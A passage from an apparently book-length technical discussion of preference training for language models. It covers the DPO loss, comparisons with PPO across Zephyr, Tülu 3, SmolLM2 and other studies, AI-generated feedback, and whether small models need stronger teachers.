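The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But the loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves

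$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, except that an answer's score is $\beta$ times the log ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Minimising the loss trains the policy directly.

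Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and a labeler prefers a plain answer about the moon landing to a padded one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Later in training, the log-probability of the plain answer has risen from −40 to −37, and that of the padded answer has fallen from −45 to −52. The scores are now 0.3 and −0.7, and the loss is 0.31, the same as for any 1-point gap in an ordinary reward model.

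The size of each update depends on how wrong the current ranking is. The gradient for a pair is weighted by $\sigma(\text{score of } y_l-\text{score of } y_w)$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.27 later. If the policy had moved equally far in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the log-probability of the plain answer had fallen by 5 and that of the padded answer by 15, the gap would again be 1 point, but the policy would write both answers less often and something else more often. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison,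 in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, even if the policy gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite.

### The engineering that remains

DPO uses no reward model or value function, and it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of generating new answers during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of such methods, advises teams that choose PPO to budget four to eight times as much for training.

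DPO still needs good comparisons and a model that already answers requests. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the supervised model that generated the answers in the data. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers, so that the reference model has been trained on similar text.

One test in the DPO paper used the large version of GPT-2, the same size that OpenAI had trained on human feedback in 2019. The model was fine-tuned on film reviews, then trained to continue reviews positively using preferences from a sentiment classifier. At any distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the classifier's true scores. The better algorithm therefore helped GPT-2, but on a style task much like the ones it had already managed in 2019.

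"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on summaries by training GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on OpenAI's human comparisons from 2020. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat those written by Reddit users about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. Human judges comparing DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone barely improved on the supervised model, so the rejected summaries were also useful.

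### A 7-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter one

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues, then applied DPO using preferences for 64,000 prompts. The dialogues and preferences came from stronger models rather than people. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 processors.

The table compares the result with other chat models from the same paper. MT-Bench is a set of two-part questions, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25.

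| Chat model | Parameters | Training after pretraining | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-α | 7B | Supervised | 24.4 | 2.75 |
| MPT-Chat | 7B | Supervised | 37.6 | 5.42 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | Supervised | 55.4 | 6.84 |
| Zephyr | 7B | Supervised, then DPO | 61.4 | 7.34 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 40B | Supervised | 55.5 | 5.17 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | Supervised, then human feedback with PPO | 69.8 | 6.86 |

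Zephyr beat Llama-2-Chat on MT-Bench with a tenth of the parameters, but DPO was not the main reason. Mistral-Instruct, which has the same base model and no preference training, already matched Llama-2-Chat. Among the three supervised 7-billion-parameter models, those with higher MMLU scores also have higher MT-Bench scores, which range from 2.75 to 6.84. DPO made a far smaller difference. The base model does not explain every gap, since Falcon-Instruct matched Mistral-Instruct on MMLU but scored much lower on MT-Bench, which suggests that its supervised training was poorer.

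Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four ways to separate the effects of the training stages. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised, then imitation of the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
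| Supervised, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The Zephyr paper describes the gain from adding DPO as large on both tests, but the gain on AlpacaEval is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so there may have been no gain on that test. The improvement on MT-Bench is clear. The final Zephyr model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench after more passes through the preference data.

Skipping the supervised stage did far more damage than skipping DPO. In an example from the paper, the model trained only with DPO correctly answered a riddle about overtaking a runner, then kept printing the markers that separate speakers in a chat. It could solve the riddle but hadn't learned the chat format. The same distinction appeared with T5-base, which needed only a few demonstrations before reinforcement learning could work.

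Another example, which the researchers admit they picked because it was favourable, concerns a startup that spends $8,000 in one year and half as much the next. The supervised model gave the total as $16,000. The model trained with DPO worked through the steps and got the correct answer, $12,000. On the follow-up question it correctly found the third year's spending, $2,000, but gave the sum of $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 as $12,000 instead of $14,000. DPO had made the model show its working, which helps, but its arithmetic was still unreliable.

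GPT-4 judged both chat tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it tends to favour long answers and models trained on its outputs. Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's ratings and Llama-2-Chat was not, so the comparison probably favours Zephyr. On MMLU, which GPT-4 does not judge, the larger Llama-2-Chat scored 8 points higher.

### Scores after each stage

A year later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reported scores for every stage of training on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a last round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AlpacaEval 2 is a harder version of the chat test and corrects for answer length. MATH contains competition problems, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

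| Model and stage | Overall average | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | PopQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised | 60.6 | 12.4 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 93.1 |
| 8B, after DPO | 64.7 | 33.5 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 87.2 |
| 8B, final | 65.1 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 29.1 | 85.5 |
| 70B, supervised | 72.6 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 94.4 |
| 70B, after DPO | 76.2 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 46.3 | 89.0 |
| 70B, final | 76.2 | 49.8 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 88.3 |

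DPO accounts for most of the improvement after supervised training. It more than doubled the small model's chat score and left its recall of facts unchanged. On average, the small model gained 4.1 points and the large one 3.6. The 405-billion-parameter version gained 2.1 on a slightly different set of tests. So above 8 billion parameters, there is no sign that preference training needs a bigger model to improve results.

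These scores also repeat the pattern of InstructGPT. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on the chat test than the supervised 70-billion-parameter model (33.5 to 26.3), although the larger model had far more knowledge. The final 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind the first ChatGPT, on the overall average (65.1 to 64.7), but it scored 29.1 on PopQA, compared with 45.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

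The Allen Institute for AI used the same recipe on its own base models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the chat models are also competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes their successors, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. They include models that write out long reasoning and a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning.

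At Hugging Face, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models in *SmolLM2*, with 1.7 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters, all with a supervised stage followed by DPO. For the largest, they tried several public preference datasets. The best, also used for Zephyr, improved scores on MT-Bench, MATH and a harder version of MMLU. The finished model scored 6.13 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.17 for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon-Instruct in 2023.

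Supervised data needed more work than DPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model was better than rivals of similar size, but after fine-tuning on public instruction data it did worse than the rivals' tuned versions, so the team had to build a new dataset, mostly from the outputs of models with 70 billion parameters or more. For the two smallest models, the team removed the hardest examples and tasks such as calling outside software, which it judged too difficult for models of that size.

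The smallest model size at which preference training measurably improves results depends on the task and the judge. If scores from the reward model used in training count, it is 360 million parameters, in experiments by Haque and colleagues. It is about 800 million for Anthropic's assistants, judged by crowdworkers, and 1.7 billion for SmolLM2 on general chat and reasoning tests. GPT-2 is within this range, so its size alone would not have ruled out a gain.

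### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO better than PPO, but later comparisons with more carefully tuned PPO reversed the result. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with each method on Anthropic's human comparisons. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

DPO's main weakness was that it worked poorly when the preference data differed from the model's own answers. In one safety test, only 55.4% of replies were safe when DPO started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference data raised this to 71.8%. When the researchers instead had the model write new answers, ranked them with a reward model and repeated DPO several times, the figure reached 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% without these steps, and its replies were more helpful. DPO takes less work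 than reinforcement learning, but some of the work it saves is then needed to collect data.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), has the most useful comparison for ranking the ingredients. They started with a supervised 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which averaged 56.8 on their tests, and changed one part of the training at a time.

| Change | Effect on the average score |
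|---|---|
| DPO on the best of 14 preference datasets | +4.2 |
| DPO on the worst of the 14 | −5.3 |
| PPO instead of DPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model with 70B parameters instead of 13B, best dataset | +0.6 |
| Extra mathematics and programming prompts for PPO, with the larger reward model | −0.4 |

The choice of data mattered most by a wide margin, and bad data was worse than none. The worst dataset, votes by volunteers on a public website, sharply lowered safety scores. Quantity mattered little, since about 9,000 human comparisons with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness worked as well as Anthropic's 159,000 without such ratings. In the best dataset, averaging the separate ratings instead of using a single overall score added 0.7 points, as much as switching from DPO to PPO.

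*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* summarizes the same study as showing an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from PPO. These figures aren't directly comparable because they are the largest gains in different categories (instruction following and truthfulness for data, mathematics for PPO). The average gain is also larger for better data than for PPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) provides further evidence that the choice of data matters. With DPO held fixed, a smaller, carefully selected mixture of public datasets beats larger single datasets.

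The larger reward model helped mainly with school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy to 62%, from 46% before preference training, when the prompts came from that test's own training set. The larger reward model was much better at choosing the best of 16 answers when tested on its own, but the policy trained with it gained little from this. Reward models matter less in these results than in the Pythia experiments, perhaps because 13 billion parameters were already enough for most of the tests.

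Ivison and colleagues also repeated the training on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using the same supervised data. This makes it possible to compare the effect of a better base model with that of better preference training, a comparison missing from their ranking.

| Test scores | Supervised | DPO | PPO | PPO, 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, average | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
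| Llama 3 8B, average | 61.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, reasoning | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 58.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction following | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction following | 42.6 | 50.4 | 56.0 | 55.8 |

(A sentence in the paper has DPO ahead of PPO on Llama 3, but the scores are the other way round.)

The newer base model raised the average score by 4.5 points, slightly more than DPO on the best data did, although it had fewer parameters. It raised reasoning by almost 11 points but did not improve instruction following, while preference training raised instruction following by 8 to 13 points and reasoning by much less. Engineering therefore seems to matter more if these models are judged by how well they follow instructions, and capability if they are judged by reasoning.

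### Whether PPO was ever the main obstacle

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of careful tuning on PPO by adding three techniques to a standard version: rescaling the estimates of how far each answer beat expectations, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. The dialogue column gives the score from a separate reward model not used in training. The other columns give the share of programming problems that Meta's 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved within five attempts.

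| Training | Dialogue | Introductory programming | Competition programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With rescaling | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| And larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| And a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Standard PPO already achieved about 94% of the total gain on dialogue, but it made the model much worse at programming, where PPO produced a gain only after tuning. Human-feedback projects between 2019 and 2022 resembled the dialogue task far more than the programming one, so this is evidence that tuning PPO was not their main problem. However, the standard version was the product of years of work and lacked the bugs of 2019.

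PPO done badly could ruin a project. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available model that a well-known open-source group had trained with PPO on Anthropic's comparisons. They found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat an untuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO let many more people use preference data because it spared them failures like this.

PPO worked well enough in 2019 to teach GPT-2 to copy text skillfully, and DPO would presumably have done the same with the same labels. PPO made training more expensive and riskier, but the labels and the base model better explain what went wrong with GPT-2's summaries.

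The programming tests also include a case where model size did matter. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama in three sizes with tuned PPO, giving a reward only if a program passed every test.

| Code Llama | Introductory: supervised → PPO | Competition: supervised → PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% → 29.4% | 2.8% → 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% → 36.4% | 3.6% → 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6% → 44.4% | 3.9% → 9.1% |

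The smallest model gained nothing and the gain grew with model size, whereas in the Tülu 3 results the smallest model gained most. The difference fits the theory, because the programming reward gave no partial credit and comparisons between chat replies do. A method can therefore require a minimum model size on hard, strictly graded problems while working on ordinary chat at every size in the same range.

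### Few parameters, but not weak

The small chat models differ from GPT-2 in much more than their last stage of training. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters, about 1% as many as GPT-3, but it was trained on 11 trillion tokens, roughly 37 times as many. Ben Allal and colleagues estimate that this took about $10^{23}$ operations and cost $250,000. GPT-3's pretraining took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, so SmolLM2, which now counts as tiny, used about a third as much compute.

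HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, gives a rough comparison across years.

| Model | Year | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 2020 | 55.0 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 2020 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2024 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 2024 | 66.4 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 2025 | 68.7 |
| Mistral 7B, two tuned versions | 2023 | 75.6 and 84.5 |

GPT-2 would probably score below 55, because it was smaller than the smallest pre-2024 model in the table and had trained on less varied text. Recent models with 1 to 2 billion parameters score between the two GPT-3 models, and Mistral 7B scores about the same as the largest GPT-3. Zephyr's makers applied DPO to Mistral 7B, a "small" model that was closer in capability to the GPT-3 of InstructGPT than to the GPT-2 of 2019.

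These scores call for some caution because the number of worked examples in the prompt varied and the Mistral models had already gone through further training. HellaSwag has also been public since 2019, so its questions may appear in training data collected since then. Lambert and colleagues found test questions in several public datasets used for later stages of training. The SmolLM2 team also used HellaSwag to choose its pretraining data. But SmolLM2 also beat the other two small models on a harder version of MMLU that the team had not looked at during training, scoring 19.4 against 11.7 and 13.7, so the progress isn't just an effect of choosing data to suit the test.

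Better methods also get more ability out of the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. SmolLM2's HellaSwag result falls far short of that rate, as it used a third of GPT-3's compute and scored 10 points lower. This is partly because its developers trained a small model for longer than is efficient, to make it cheap to run. The rate of progress evidently depends a great deal on which skill is measured and what the developers were aiming for.

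Much of the added capability came from a different kind of engineering. During the last trillion tokens of SmolLM2's pretraining, the team switched to its best mathematics and programming data, and the model's average mathematics score rose from 7.3 to 22.1 with no change in size. Earlier in the run, after 8 trillion tokens, the model had begun to beat chance on multiple-choice questions that require picking a letter, which earlier studies had found difficult for small models. These results support part of Schulman's claim about what people with full hindsight could have built in 2018.

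The small chat models therefore show that human-feedback training doesn't require tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It may still require a minimum level of capability, because their base models were already well ahead of GPT-2 before preference training. Researchers can now test this more cleanly, because the OLMo 2 team published thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at different points in pretraining. They could give the same supervised and DPO training to early and late checkpoints of a single 7-billion-parameter model, which would vary capability while keeping the number of parameters and the methods fixed. If there is a threshold, DPO would add almost nothing to checkpoints from before a certain point in pretraining.

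## Feedback from stronger models

Zephyr, SmolLM2 and many other small chat models learned from the answers or judgements of much larger models, a practice known as distillation. This makes them weaker evidence against a capability threshold. If developers could make a good 7-billion-parameter assistant only once something like GPT-4 existed, the threshold may apply to the teacher model instead of the student. Whether it does depends on how capable the teacher has to be, and on whether people or weaker models could teach the student just as well.

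### GPT-4 as the labeler

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built the preference dataset that Zephyr later learned from. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including people's conversations with ChatGPT and questions with false premises.
2. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4. Each model also received an extra instruction, such as to be honest, which made the answers more varied.
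3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of every score and had to justify its ratings.
4. They turned the ratings into pairs. *UltraFeedback* counts about 340,000 of them, but the version commonly used for DPO keeps one pair per prompt. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains, the answer with the highest overall score becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

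Suppose four answers to the moon prompt scored 4.5, 4, 3 and 1.5. The first would be the preferred answer, and the rejected one could be almost as good, with a score of 4, or far worse, with a score of 1.5.

The stronger models contributed answers as well as ratings. Four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, so GPT-4 answered about 24% of the prompts, and at least one of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard answered about 58%. A small model trained on these answers therefore often learns from ones it would rarely have written itself. In OpenAI's early projects, by contrast, labelers mostly chose among answers from models much like the one being trained.

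GPT-4's labels cost less than human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that comparing two Reddit summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices and $0.67 with a human labeling service. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1,000 comparisons of chat answers cost $12 with a group of language models and $300 with crowdworkers. Neither estimate covers the work of training labelers or writing good prompts for the models.

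GPT-4 also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 made the same choice as a student 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. Random choices would agree about 33% of the time.

GPT-4's verdicts were much more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues found that a crowdworker disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time. When they asked GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, one verdict disagreed with the majority of three others 10% of the time.

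Consistent labels can still share a bias, such as GPT-4's preference for long answers. GPT-4 also judged one of Cui and colleagues' models more harshly than people did on reasoning questions. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results matched people's verdicts more closely than they matched GPT-4's.

### How capable the judge has to be

Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They trained one copy of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest. Human evaluators preferred the summaries of the model trained on human labels to those of a supervised baseline 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on AI labels. When they compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often.

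The researchers then tried smaller labelers. They showed each labeler every pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the two verdicts.

| Labeler | Agreement with people | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |

A judge choosing at random would agree with people half the time and choose the same position half the time. XS agreed with people somewhat more often than that, but it also chose the same position slightly more often, and that position was nearly always the second.

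The 78% for PaLM 2 L, the largest model, is slightly higher than the 73–77% agreement that OpenAI reported among people, but it doesn't show that the model judged summaries better than people did. Lee and colleagues tested the models only on comparisons where the human labeler had been confident, which are easier.

Using a weak labeler hurt the trained model less than the table suggests. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the supervised baseline 68% of the time when XS was the labeler and 71% of the time when L was, a difference that was not statistically significant. After correcting for the length of the summaries, both figures were 59%.

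One likely reason is that many of the small labeler's errors were random. If agreement with people is a fair measure of accuracy, the formula for label noise implies that a labeler that is right 62.7% of the time must supply about five times as many labels as one that is right 78% of the time. The project had tens of thousands of comparisons, so a reward model could average out many of the errors. The reward model trained on XS's labels matched people's choices on 66.4% of new comparisons, higher than XS's own rate on easier comparisons.

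Lee and colleagues also had XS rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without using a reward model. This raised the win rate over the baseline to 74%. On helpful conversation, where the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, the win rate was 66%, about the same as with human feedback (64%). A model can therefore improve by learning from its own judgements, at least on ordinary tasks. But Google had already trained XS to follow instructions, and the paper doesn't give its number of parameters, so we can't compare its size with GPT-2's.

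Judging harm seems to need a larger model. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models 438 pairs of replies and asked which was more helpful, honest or harmless. Accuracy rose with model size, and reasoning step by step before answering helped the larger models considerably. The trend suggested that models larger than Anthropic's largest, which had 52 billion parameters, would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

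Anthropic later used AI feedback for harmlessness in Constitutional AI, where a model labeled 182,831 comparisons. The method still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and it started from an assistant already trained on human feedback. It therefore built on an earlier success with human labels.

### Small models that criticise themselves

Constitutional AI requires a model to do more than choose between two answers. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) found that most models of the time were poor at criticism, especially of their own answers.

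Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using DPO for the second stage. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's MT-Bench score dropped from 6.05 to 5.46. Some answers also ended by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang concluded that the ability to self-improve may appear only in larger models.

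The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Zhang traced the loops to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers used for training, which a simple filter could have removed. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels, so the small model judged itself only in the first stage. The experiment also included no larger model for comparison. Anthropic's models developed a similar fault when Bai and colleagues trained them for too long, adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

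Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-criticism without further training. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, disabled their refusals of harmful requests, and had each model answer such requests, criticise its answers and rewrite them. Llama 3.1, and a version of it distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, produced much less harmful text after rewriting. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little. Their criticisms often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to make a harmful answer better.

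General knowledge doesn't explain the difference. With refusals disabled, the distilled Llama scored only 55.7 on MMLU, while Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 both scored above 70. The procedure for disabling refusals may explain more of it. The procedure lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement by 20 points, almost to chance, yet the model could still identify many harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 seems to have retained the knowledge but stopped applying it when writing freely.

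Self-criticism can help small models as well as large ones. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared rewriting after a criticism with rewriting directly, the criticism improved the small models' rewritten answers but made almost no difference to the large models'. Even the 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate, although the rewritten answers were usually less harmful.

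### Whether a stronger teacher is necessary

One argument is that distillation only moved the capability threshold to the stronger model. Nobody in 2019 had a model that could rate answers as GPT-4 does, or write the answers GPT-4 rated most highly. Even a team that fully understood DPO could not have made Zephyr's training data with GPT-2. On this view, the quality of small chat models comes from the capability of other models, so it is weak evidence of what careful engineering could have achieved earlier.

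This convincingly explains how Zephyr came about, but people can also be the teacher. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT of 2022 learned from human demonstrations and comparisons, with no stronger language model to judge its answers. Dubois and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher. They fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations, then applied PPO using labels from each for the same 10,000 prompts. Crowdworkers compared the resulting models' answers with those from text-davinci-003.

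| Training of LLaMA 7B | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Supervised | 44% |
| Supervised, then PPO on deliberately noisy AI labels | 43% |
| Supervised, then PPO on GPT-4's labels | 50% |
| Supervised, then PPO on human labels | 55% |

Human labels gave the best result, so GPT-4 was convenient but not necessary for a model of this size. How much better the human labels were is less certain, because the judges came from the same group of crowdworkers who supplied them. The judges also liked long answers, and PPO on human labels more than doubled answer length.

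The noisy labels came from a mixture of 13 simulated judges, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. Reversing a quarter of labels halves the term $2a-1$ in the formula for label noise, so it takes four times as many labels to compensate. The 10,000 comparisons were therefore only about as informative as 2,500 without the reversals. With the same base model and algorithm, training on consistent labels produced a gain of 6 points, while training on the noisy labels produced none.

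The supervised stage raised the win rate by about 38 points, more than any of the labels did. Its demonstrations came from the Alpaca dataset, which a stronger OpenAI model had written, so the project did have a strong teacher. People can also write demonstrations, at greater cost, as InstructGPT's labelers did for most of that project's.

### Learning from weak models

A teacher model may not even have to be better than its student. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that, in preference training, a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes.

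They first tested this on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. When DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it learned to use more headings rather than to use three, and the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1.

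The main experiment used the supervised 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Its developers had made their preference data with large models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o's ratings. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts, but took the preferred answer from a small model and the rejected answer from an even smaller one, without checking which was better.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
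|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 tests. The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the original. Even answers from a model that scored 11 points lower than the student helped.

A simplified model explains how this is possible. Suppose that each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and that $\theta^*$ is the direction of a perfect model. A model with direction $\theta$ makes errors at a rate that depends only on the angle between them:

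$$\text{error rate}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(\theta,\theta^*)\big)$$

Let $\theta_c$ be the model that writes the preferred answers and $\theta_r$ the one that writes the rejected answers, both of length 1. Preference training pushes the student along $\theta_c-\theta_r$. The useful part of that push is

$$\langle\theta_c-\theta_r,\theta^*\rangle=\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$$

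which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second. If the two cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the teachers are right about 60% and 53% of the time. They can still improve a student with a cosine of 0.8, who is right about 80% of the time. The rest of the push is noise, but in a space with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes. Training has to stop before the noise builds up.

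Real language models don't always behave this way. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, training on the pairs made Tülu worse. They suspected that both answers were so much better than Tülu's own that training it to avoid the rejected one suppressed good behaviour. Among the other datasets, a larger difference in quality between the paired answers generally helped, up to a point.

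The "weak" teachers were also weak only by 2025 standards. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 59.7 on MMLU, and Tülu had already learned from human demonstrations and GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI had several sizes of GPT-2 in 2019 and could have paired their answers the same way, but this experiment doesn't show whether a model could have learned anything useful from the difference between two models that poor. It does show that preference training doesn't need a teacher above the student's level, so the capability threshold can't simply apply to the teacher instead of the student.

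### Style and ability

If distillation copies only the manner of a good assistant, people may rate a small model highly even if it isn't capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations.

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but scores on tests of knowledge and programming didn't improve, and sometimes fell. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model each explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

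More imitation data hardly changed people's ratings, but a larger base model raised them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models. Imitation can still teach a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia greatly improved accuracy on similar questions, but covering everything ChatGPT knows would take an enormous amount of data.

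GPT-2 XL had twice as many parameters as the model in OpenAI's 2019 project, and it learned from far better demonstrations than anyone had then. It began to stay on task, which the untuned model often failed to do, but it was still the weakest of the three. The experiment used imitation rather than human feedback, so it isn't the missing rerun of the 2019 project. Still, it suggests that good data could have made GPT-2 behave like an assistant, though its answers would often have been wrong.

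Work with preference data partly confirms this. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model using PPO and a reward model trained mainly on AI feedback. This raised its average win rate in chat comparisons from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3.

But a student can gain more than style. In Geng and colleagues' best run, Tülu's score on competition mathematics rose from 31.2 to 42.6, while its score on recalling facts rose only from 29.6 to 31.7. The original Tülu 3 data had much the same effect. A model can get better at using what it knows, for example by writing out its working, without learning many new facts. But the small Qwen2.5 model that wrote the preferred answers scored 63.1 on the same mathematics test, so Tülu may have gained partly by copying better solutions. Copying better solutions can't explain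 every gain, because answers from Llama 3.2 raised Tülu's score on school mathematics from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3.2 itself scored only 75.7.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning for reasoning

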